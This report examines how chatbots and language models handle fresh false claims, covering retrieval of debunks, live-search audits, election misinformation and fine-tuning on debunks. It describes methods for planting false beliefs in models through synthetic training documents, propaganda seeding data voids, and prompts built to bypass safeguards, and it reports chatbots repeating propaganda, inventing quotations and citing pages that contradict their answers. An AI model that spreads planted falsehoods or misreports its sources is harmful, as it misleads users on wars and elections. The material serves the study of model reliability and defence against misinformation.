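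The wording and placement of the document also matter. In two older experiments, models kept their trained answers about 47% and about 4% of the time when a document contradicted them. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the documents. In the first experiment, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, which left details that no longer fitted, while the second used fluent passages written for the purpose. This suggests that records should be written as coherent explanations, although no experiment in the paper tests this directly. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2024 accepted false text more often when the user sent it as a separate message than when it was in the same message as the question. The difference was 5 to 8 percentage points for most models and about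 22 for Mistral 7B.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that a model's choice between its context and the knowledge stored in its weights corresponds to a single direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Shifting the activations along that direction made the model rely more on one source or the other. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked when the model had to use retrieved documents. An operator with access to the weights could use this to make a model follow its records without retraining it, but the model would presumably follow a false document more readily as well.

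Models should therefore not always follow the document. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tests models on events after their cutoff, where they should follow the evidence because their earlier beliefs are outdated or missing. It also tests them on evidence that the researchers deliberately falsified, to see whether they resist it.

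It can be hard for a user to notice when a model fails to follow good evidence. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) looks for such failures in GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, using 225 facts that changed after the model was trained, in areas such as medicine, finance and sport. It calls a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer. A reader who doesn't open the link would think the answer was well sourced.

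### Which step limits the result

For a record to produce a correct answer, the system has to search, find the right record and follow it. The chance of a correct rejection is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

P(correct rejection) = P(searches) × P(finds the right record) × P(follows it)

The study by DeVerna and colleagues gives rough values for two of them. Their software searched the store for every claim, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time. GPT-4o then gave PolitiFact's exact rating for 86% of claims. Assuming it was right only when it had the summary, it followed the summary 0.86 / 0.98 = 88% of the time. By the same calculation, Llama 3.2 3B followed it only 42% of the time.

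These figures probably understate how often the models rejected false claims, because labeling a "Pants on Fire" claim "False" counted as an error. GPT-4o with both search and summaries missed 36% of the "Pants on Fire" claims, and it labeled as "False" roughly 330 claims that had other ratings. Most of those were probably "Pants on Fire" claims, so the model had in effect rejected them correctly.

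| Situation | Searches | Finds | Follows | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software checks the store for every question | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 86% |
| The model decides whether to search | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 52% |
| The claim is a week old | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 27% |
| The model has already answered differently | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 70% |

The 0.60 is an assumption. The 0.31 multiplies the 98% search success rate by the 32% of narratives about the 2022 US midterm elections that fact-checkers had covered within a week. The 0.71 is GPT-5.5's rate for popular subjects after it had already answered. The values come from different models and kinds of claims, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict any product's performance.

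Raising the smallest factor to 1 gives the largest gain, because it divides the product by that factor's old value. If the model searches only 60% of the time, making it search for every question raises correct rejections from 52% to 86%, while making it always follow the records it finds would raise them only to 59%. For the week-old claim, always following the records would bring correct rejections to only 31%, because most of the records don't exist yet. Faster fact-checking would help there, but a better model or ranking method would hardly make a difference.

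The formula leaves out correct answers that a model gives without the record. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, for example, Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about changed facts without search. If a model rejected half of the false claims for which it had no record, the 52% in the table would rise to about 72%, but the debunk would not have caused the extra 20 points.

### Notices and blocked answers

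A developer can skip the search by writing the debunk into the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. A notice about the monastery might read: "If a user asks about the fire at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra on 15 June 2026, note that Ukrainian investigators found parts of a Russian drone at the site. Russia's claim about a Patriot missile conflicts with this evidence." The first two factors in the product are then 1 for this claim, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the model follows the notice.

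The notice takes up space in every conversation, including those about recipes, so a developer could not handle thousands of debunks this way. The method suits a few urgent claims, such as a false ballot deadline in the week before an election. Only the developer, or a company with its own product built on the model, can add a notice. The developer also has to remove it when the verdict changes.

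A general warning takes less work, because nobody has to list the false claims. Han and colleagues gave six models multiple-choice questions along with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. They counted how often a model switched to that answer on questions it could answer correctly without the paragraph. Then they added a system prompt instruction telling the model to answer from its own knowledge if the supplied text appeared to contain incorrect information. On one set of questions, the switching rate fell by 69.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 20.1 for GPT-4o mini, but barely changed for four small open-weight models.

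That kind of warning works because the right answer is already in the model's weights, which isn't the case for a claim invented after training ended. The warning may even make the model distrust the debunk, as GPT-5.5 distrusted nearly every document when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge. For new claims, a notice about the specific claim therefore seems safer than general advice to be sceptical.

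The crudest measure is to stop answering. NPR's test of false narratives also covered the AI summaries that search engines show above their links. After the reporters sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. NPR doesn't report how this happened, and Bing had shown summaries for fewer than half of the test queries, so some of the change could be due to chance. Google told NPR it had already updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag.

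Blocking can work within minutes, and it can be used before fact-checkers have finished because it needs no agreed replacement for the false claim. But it doesn't correct the claim. A person who asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery and gets a page of links instead of a summary is still left with the false premise. Blocking only that exact question would also miss rewordings such as "What made Kyiv shell its own cathedral?", while blocking every question about the monastery would hide accurate answers about the damage and the repairs.

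## How well do chatbots with live web search handle fresh false claims?

A chatbot that searches the open web uses documents nobody chose in advance, so it may find the debunk, a page that spreads the false claim, or an article about a different event. In tests from 2026, the best chatbots answered most questions about same-day news correctly, and six popular ones debunked about three quarters of the state propaganda that reporters asked them about. They did much worse when a question included one wrong detail about a real event.

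### Facts published a few hours earlier

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on news that was usually less than a day old. They collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to turn the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. Each chatbot answered using its own web search. None could have learned the new facts in training, because their knowledge cutoffs came before the test.

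Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% of questions correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%). Much of this accuracy came from search. Switching it off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the questions from the US and Canadian service. The five answer options also helped. Removing them for one day's questions in April lowered average accuracy from 86.9% to about 71%, which is probably closer to what users get, since they don't give the chatbot answers to choose from.

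Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found no useful page, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but English-language pages gave 10–12%, and a chatbot that found those pages answered from them. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the right page. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact split is uncertain, but the main difficulty was clearly finding the right page. In the PolitiFact test of a curated store, the search succeeded 98% of the time.

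The same mistake could happen with a debunk. A chatbot asked about the fire at the Kyiv monastery might find an article about an earlier strike on the city and answer from that. The BBC questions were also easier than questions about many debunks would be, because other outlets usually carried the same facts. Claude never cited the BBC and still got 90.4% right. A refutation by a small newsroom such as Gwara Media may exist on only one page, and if the search misses that page, the chatbot has no other source for the refutation.

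### A wrong detail in the question

For four days of the test, Suzgun and colleagues also asked questions in which they had changed one detail of a real US or Canadian story. One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that a different organisation had published. Another asked about the make-up of a group of six avalanche survivors, when the story had described the nine victims. For these questions, the chatbots could also choose "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots each got 100 of these questions.

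| Model | Right answer to altered questions | Pointed out the wrong detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

All four scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. GPT-5's 19% is about what random guessing among six options would give.

The first column of results probably makes the chatbots look worse than they would in conversation. Claude noticed the wrong detail in 78% of cases but often chose a wrong option anyway. In a chat, the user would at least have read that something was wrong with the question. The share of wrong details that a model points out is therefore the more useful measure for debunking, and it still ranges from 36% to 80%. Grok 4 had the opposite weakness, often choosing the right option without mentioning the wrong detail, which would leave the user's mistake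 uncorrected.

These questions also differ from questions about a circulating falsehood. Nobody had been spreading the claim about the Heritage Foundation, so there was no published debunk to find, and the chatbot had to notice the mismatch by itself. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive because they come from four days of English questions and one way of inserting errors. The results are a better guide to the first hours of a false claim, before anyone has refuted it, than to the weeks afterwards.

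### State propaganda that someone has already debunked

NPR and NewsGuard tested that later period in mid-July 2026, using 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. The six chatbots each answered one neutral and one leading question per narrative, for a total of 180 answers. About three quarters of the answers met all of NPR's criteria for a debunk. NPR counted "muddled" answers as failures.

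NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed only if it never challenged the false narrative, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated it. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed on most of them.

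Google's spokesperson objected that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. This is a fair point, since three quarters is the chance that a chatbot debunks a piece of state propaganda when someone asks about it, and doesn't measure what share of all chatbot answers are false. But chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so even a rare question comes from many people.

The sources a chatbot finds also seem to affect how well it handles false claims. In NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This doesn't prove that the sites caused the failures, because the narratives Claude failed on may have had little reliable coverage for it to find.

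### Asking before and after the fact-check

Full Fact tested how chatbots' answers change after a debunk is published. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models.

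Several models corrected themselves within days. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro first accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, then rejected it once a fact-check was online. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other errors, including a false claim that the activist Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

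Other errors persisted in some models. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to reject a fake photograph of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to call it real. Grok continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine. Publishing a debunk therefore doesn't guarantee that every model will use it, even among models from the same company.

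In one case Grok replaced an old error with a new one. Asked whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, it correctly answered no but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check, Grok dropped the invented quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Because the model generates each answer from scratch, it can introduce a new mistake even when it corrects an earlier one.

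Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its list. It also had no comparison group of claims that stayed unchecked, and some of the improved answers may be due to other news reports or to chance. The answers that cite its articles are the best evidence that its debunks caused the improvement.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its programming interface, not the ChatGPT that consumers see, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The second objection matters a great deal, because most of the errors concerned pictures and footage, and a model that cannot open a post has to answer without seeing what it shows. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact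 had contacted it, presumably with the fact-checks already online, so the result is weak evidence about the answers people got beforehand. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three models, also made two of the errors that persisted.

### Why the failure rates differ so much

NewsGuard's own audits often give higher failure rates than its test with NPR. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

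Including the missing category changes how the results should be interpreted. The debunk share for each August in this table is 100% minus the other two figures.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots both debunked and repeated more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, which was possible because they had stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard counts refusals as failures in its monthly reports, so the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. But in a press release, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average fail rate had doubled, which is roughly true only if refusals aren't counted as failures.

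Whether the chatbots improved overall depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer. A refusal doesn't help someone deciding whether to evacuate, but a person who reads propaganda presented as fact is worse off. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to AI companies giving chatbots web access and making them answer more of the prompts they used to decline.

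The choice of claims also has a large effect. The share of false answers rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, and the chatbots can't have become that much worse in a month. Each audit uses ten claims, so a single claim that drew false answers from every chatbot in every wording would add ten percentage points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports more than 28% for January 2026, but for the same reason this is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

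Malicious prompts raise the rate further. The US broadcaster Voice of America reported in 2024 that these prompts, a third of the total in NewsGuard's tests, produced about 70% of the falsehoods chatbots repeated. If that held in August 2024, the overall rate of 18% would correspond to about 38% for malicious prompts and 8% for the other two kinds. NPR used no malicious prompts. NewsGuard defends using them in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that propagandists really do use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test safeguards, but it has little to do with updating a model on new debunks, since someone who sets out to write propaganda isn't being misled by the answer.

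The age of the claims has the opposite effect, because NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, when there may be few debunks to find, whereas some of the narratives in NPR's test were seven months old. Results also depend on which products are tested. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, while Perplexity, an AI search engine that had debunked every claim a year earlier, did so in almost half.

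NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells AI companies data on false claims and unreliable websites, including FAILSafe, which supplies debunks for use as safeguards, and high failure rates help sell these products. In the joint test with NPR, NPR scored the answers against NewsGuard's material and the chatbots did well, which is some reassurance that NewsGuard's claims and fact-checks are not rigged against chatbots.

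### Planted propaganda or missing information

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish huge amounts of material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) points out that few people read these sites and argues that the network publishes so much to influence AI models. Critics of Russian propaganda call this tactic LLM grooming. It could work by getting false claims into a model's training data or by filling the search results a chatbot reads. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on foreign influence, cites John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist who told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

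Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less of a problem. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, using four instances of each chatbot in each place. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Eight percent of the answers cited a Pravda site, and most of those warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader.

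Their explanation is the data void, a topic on which a search returns few or no reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate. Three of their prompts concerned false claims that major outlets had widely debunked. The other ten were narrower. NewsGuard had used five of them, and the other five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the narrow prompts. If the network had broadly changed how the models answer, some citations should have appeared for the well-known claims too.

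Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard's general reply to critics is that repeating an audit weeks later will give different results, because new debunks appear and companies adjust their systems. That could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard published its report on 18 March, five weeks before the other test, and the report drew wide attention to the network's claims.

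The two explanations are largely compatible. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and reported that a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed him. Hardly anything else online mentioned a pilot of that name, so chatbots that searched for the name found mainly the invented story, and several repeated it. The claim was planted deliberately, and it worked because of a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target or even create such voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it republishes stories whether or not Western media have covered them.

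The evidence that planted text has a lasting effect on model weights is weaker. Dougan's remarks show only what propagandists hope to achieve, and training can't be the reason a chatbot repeats a claim that is only days old. But the Alyukov study is small and didn't test every alternative explanation, so it can't rule out that planted text has affected other models or answers on other topics.

Blocking specific websites is not enough to correct a chatbot. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same narratives from other propaganda outlets. The French company Mistral told NewsGuard that it blocks untrustworthy sites, yet its chatbot cited China's state news agency Xinhua in support of a false claim about Taiwan in 2026. Publishing a reliable page where none exists seems more promising, because it gives the chatbot something to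 cite whichever site carries the falsehood next. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack that supports this, in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

### The same question in another language

A data void can exist in one language but not another. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten pro-China false claims. When asked neutral or leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, but it said yes and cited Xinhua when asked in Mandarin.

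Subject matters at least as much as language. Five of the claims were about Taiwan and five were aimed at the West.

| False claims about | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| the West | 15% repeated | 25% repeated |
| Taiwan | 33% repeated | 38% repeated |

In English, the chatbots did 18 points worse on claims about Taiwan than on claims about Western subjects. They did at most ten points worse in Mandarin than in English, and three of them, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did slightly better in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media rarely cover Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media with a large share of the available pages. All of these differences are rough because each group had only five claims.

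In the BBC test, the six chatbots did worse only in Hindi, averaging 79.3% on Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five services. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues ran every search from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the results towards English pages. BBC Hindi also carries more of the local stories that chatbots handle poorly in any language.

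Chatbots can also help by searching across languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunk and summarised it in his own language. An ordinary search would probably never have turned it up.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Several organisations audited chatbots before the US midterms of 3 November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June, all with web search. It asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. For each state, five questions contained a false or misleading claim about its elections, and the other 15 were ordinary questions about how to vote.

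The models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish. They affirmed a claim in only four of the 300 English answers and seven of the 300 Spanish ones. Otherwise, they took no clear position or declined to respond. A language model graded the answers, and people checked 5% of them. In that sample its grades were 92% to 100% accurate, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that the models did better in English.

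The models did worse on ordinary questions. Their answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong 29% of the time in English and 45% of the time in Spanish. For example, Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a ballot signature that officials cannot verify, but every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline of five business days. Many models also told Pennsylvania voters that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

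Chatbots are better at rejecting election conspiracies than at explaining election rules. The conspiracies had been around for years and journalists had refuted them at length, whereas the rules had changed recently and pages describing the old ones were still online. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore advise election officials to look for outdated pages and documents on their own sites. Chatbots could likewise repeat an old verdict that a new debunk has replaced if the earlier article stays up without a correction.

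Chatbots still did better when they searched. Only a third of the answers without a citation were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions. However, de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, and a chatbot's answer can change from one attempt to the next. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their prompts in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent 17% of the time about whether it supported the false claim.

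Closer to the election, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 contested races. In the October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Those figures come from an NPR report summarised in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

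The *Washington Post* asked chatbots for 3,000 voter guides. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that ChatGPT told a Missouri voter about a Senate race that wasn't taking place. Many of the errors in the guides came from AI-generated websites. An earlier Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections (*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, Bloomberg Government, May 2026). The two studies' error rates aren't directly comparable, because a long voter guide offers many more chances for a mistake than a short answer about a deadline, and Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained any error.

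Few voters seem to have relied on such answers. Wilkins cites a late October Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. People may undercount their use, because an AI summary can appear above ordinary search results without anyone asking for it.

The high refutation rates for false claims come mostly from old and familiar subjects, such as voting machines and voting by noncitizens. Even on these, the models did better with specific past allegations of fraud than with vaguer worries. Only Grok refuted the claim in a question about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues think that models depend heavily on existing fact-checks, and they warn against assuming similar results for new or very local claims. A false report on election morning that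 one county had closed its polling stations would not yet have been fact-checked when the first voters asked about it.

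## Does fine-tuning on debunks teach a model that the claims are false?

Fine-tuning on debunks can teach a model either to reject a claim or to assert it, depending largely on the wording. In experiments from 2026, models repeated a false story almost as often after training on documents that labelled it as fabricated as after training on documents with no label. When the documents put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, models mostly learned to reject it.

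### What next-word training rewards

Next-word training adjusts the weights to give each actual next word in a document a higher probability. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(word | all the words before it)

No term in this sum depends on whether a sentence is true. A label such as "this story is false" adds a few words for the model to predict, and training on it mainly makes the model better at predicting such labels.

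Suppose every training document states that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and every one carries a notice that the story is invented. (Noah Lyles won the race.) Two different models would predict these documents equally well. Model A gives Sheeran's name a probability of 0.9 after a notice and gives Lyles 0.9 everywhere else. Model B gives Sheeran 0.9 everywhere. Both have a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11, on Sheeran's name, because they differ only on passages without a notice, and the training data contain no such passages about the race. A user's question comes without a notice, so model A answers "Lyles" and model B answers "Sheeran".

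Adding an ordinary report of Lyles's win to the training data would separate the two models. Model A's loss on his name would again be 0.11. Model B has at most 0.1 of its probability left for Lyles, so its loss would be at least 2.3, and training would push it towards model A. Moving the denial into the sentence also helps. In "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", the denial follows the name, so training makes the denial more likely.

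### Six fabricated claims

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that real models end up much like model B, and named the effect negation neglect. They made up six claims, including the one about Sheeran and another that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences to the start and end of each document, warning that the content was fabricated and should not be believed.

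The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions of four types, including some designed to detect a model that only repeats the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on unlabelled documents | 92.4% |
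| Training on labelled documents | 88.6% |
| Training on labelled documents that also give the true account | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with the denial inside the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
| Labelled documents in the context, without training | 15.3% |

The labels reduced a 90-point rise in belief by only 3.8 points. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Other qualifiers also failed. For example, when the documents called a claim fictional or gave it a 3% chance of being true, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's belief in it rose from 12.0% to more than 97%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 also showed negation neglect.

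The 15.3% in the last row shows that the model can understand the labels. When a denial is in the context, it can affect the answer directly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces part of this process to attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Heads that support the original answer attend less to it when the prompt is negated. After training, the user's question comes without the label, so the model has only what its weights retained.

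Adding the true account, such as Lyles's win, cut belief by more than half, but had the least effect on the most plausible claims. The in-sentence denials worked best. The 7% belief rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, worked as a dentist. After training on documents denying this, the model denied it in open questions but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap, because the denials had linked the name to the job. When the researchers masked the words related to dentistry, so that the model still read them but they didn't count toward the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

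These experiments extended a result from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of generated documents per claim. Some versions opened with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and others also listed which parts were untrue. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked, but the notices reduced belief only in egregiously false claims, such as one that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

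This is a problem for war reporting, because most false claims about a war are plausible. The story about Ukrainian soldiers deserting from French hospitals doesn't contradict any law of physics, and a model trained before April 2026 has learned little else that would contradict it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted well whether it would accept the claim afterwards. Labels are therefore least likely to work on plausible recent claims, which are most of what fact-checkers would want to add.

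### Why a model drops the label

One possible explanation is that the model cannot fit the documents without accepting the claim. Mayne and colleagues ruled this out with a two-stage experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first stage, they trained the model on labelled documents and on answers to 150 questions in which it denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still rejecting the claim. Its loss on unseen labelled documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value it reached without the extra answers, so a model that rejects the claim can fit the documents as well as one that accepts it.

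In the second stage, the researchers removed the extra answers and continued training on the labelled documents, and the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. They attribute this to an inductive bias, a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, which favours treating the claim as true. They leave open where this bias comes from, so their account describes the problem more precisely but doesn't fully explain it.

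Some models also have trouble representing denials. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines statements of the form "this city is not in that country". In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any assistant training, the internal signal that separated true statements from false ones tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Fine-tuning on example answers corrected this. But the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged such statements perfectly, so trouble with "not" can't be the general cause of negation neglect.

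The experiments differ from a developer's normal training in several ways, and critics have asked whether the effect would survive:

- **Model size.** A larger model might learn what the labels mean. The evidence so far points the other way. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in implanted claims stayed level or grew as models went from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the main negation neglect result comes from a model with 397 billion. Nobody has published the same test on the leading models of late 2026.
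- **Learning rate.** This setting controls how far each training step moves the weights. Fine-tuning on one claim may move them so far that the model overlearns the story. Lower rates, with the documents spread among many others as in pretraining, might preserve the label. Mayne and colleagues agree that this is worth testing.
- **LoRA.** The small added correction that LoRA learns might change what a model says more than what it knows. The results were stable when the researchers varied the size of the correction, but they did not try training all the weights.

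A broader objection is that models trained on the Harry Potter books do not treat Hogwarts as real. If every label failed in pretraining, models would constantly confuse fact and fiction. But many other pages describe Harry Potter as a series of novels, so this is more like training with the true account than training with a label alone.

Retracted scientific papers are closer to a natural test, because a retraction is often just a notice above the unchanged text. In rough early trials, the team behind the negation neglect work found that some models gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. The training data may also have included the original papers without the notices, so the trials can't show that the models ignored the notices.

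### Training on answers instead of documents

A developer can avoid the labelled document by training on examples in which a user raises the claim and the model rejects it. Training software usually masks the user's message, so the false claim there adds nothing to the loss. When Slocum and colleagues tried to implant false claims through conversations, masking the user's side made the implanting less effective.

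*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes fine-tuning on debunks as a form of immunisation. The researchers paired 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science with corrections and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so about 5% of the examples were debunks. On 200 false claims outside the training data, four small models' average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones.

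This gain may partly reflect a general tendency to reject claims, because all 200 test claims were false and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make models refuse legitimate questions, but they did not measure how often their models rejected true claims. The test also covered only new claims, so it doesn't show whether the models learned the particular debunks they were trained on, which is what someone updating a model needs to know.

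Masking can also have unintended effects. In a short unpublished experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message, masked it, and trained the model on a full document as the reply. The model did not adopt the claim at all. A likely reason is that it could predict the document from the paragraph, which left little for the weights to store.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a similar layout to make a model believe false facts. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a masked tag. The model learned to act on whatever the tag contained, including false facts it had not seen in training. Anyone who puts debunks in this format should therefore make sure the reply contradicts the claim, or the model may learn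 to trust any claim in its context.

### Models trained after a fact-check appears

Developers also train on fact-checks without choosing to, because web crawls pick them up. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a 2026 audit, suggests that this helps. It covers 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses, repeated it in 3%, and left its truth unclear in 16%.

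The audited models rejected 93% of fabrications that at least one member of the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked, and 76% of those that no member had debunked. In an exploratory analysis, the models also repeated vocabulary from corrections published before their training ended. According to the audit, a single fact-check can make a model reject a claim it would otherwise hedge on.

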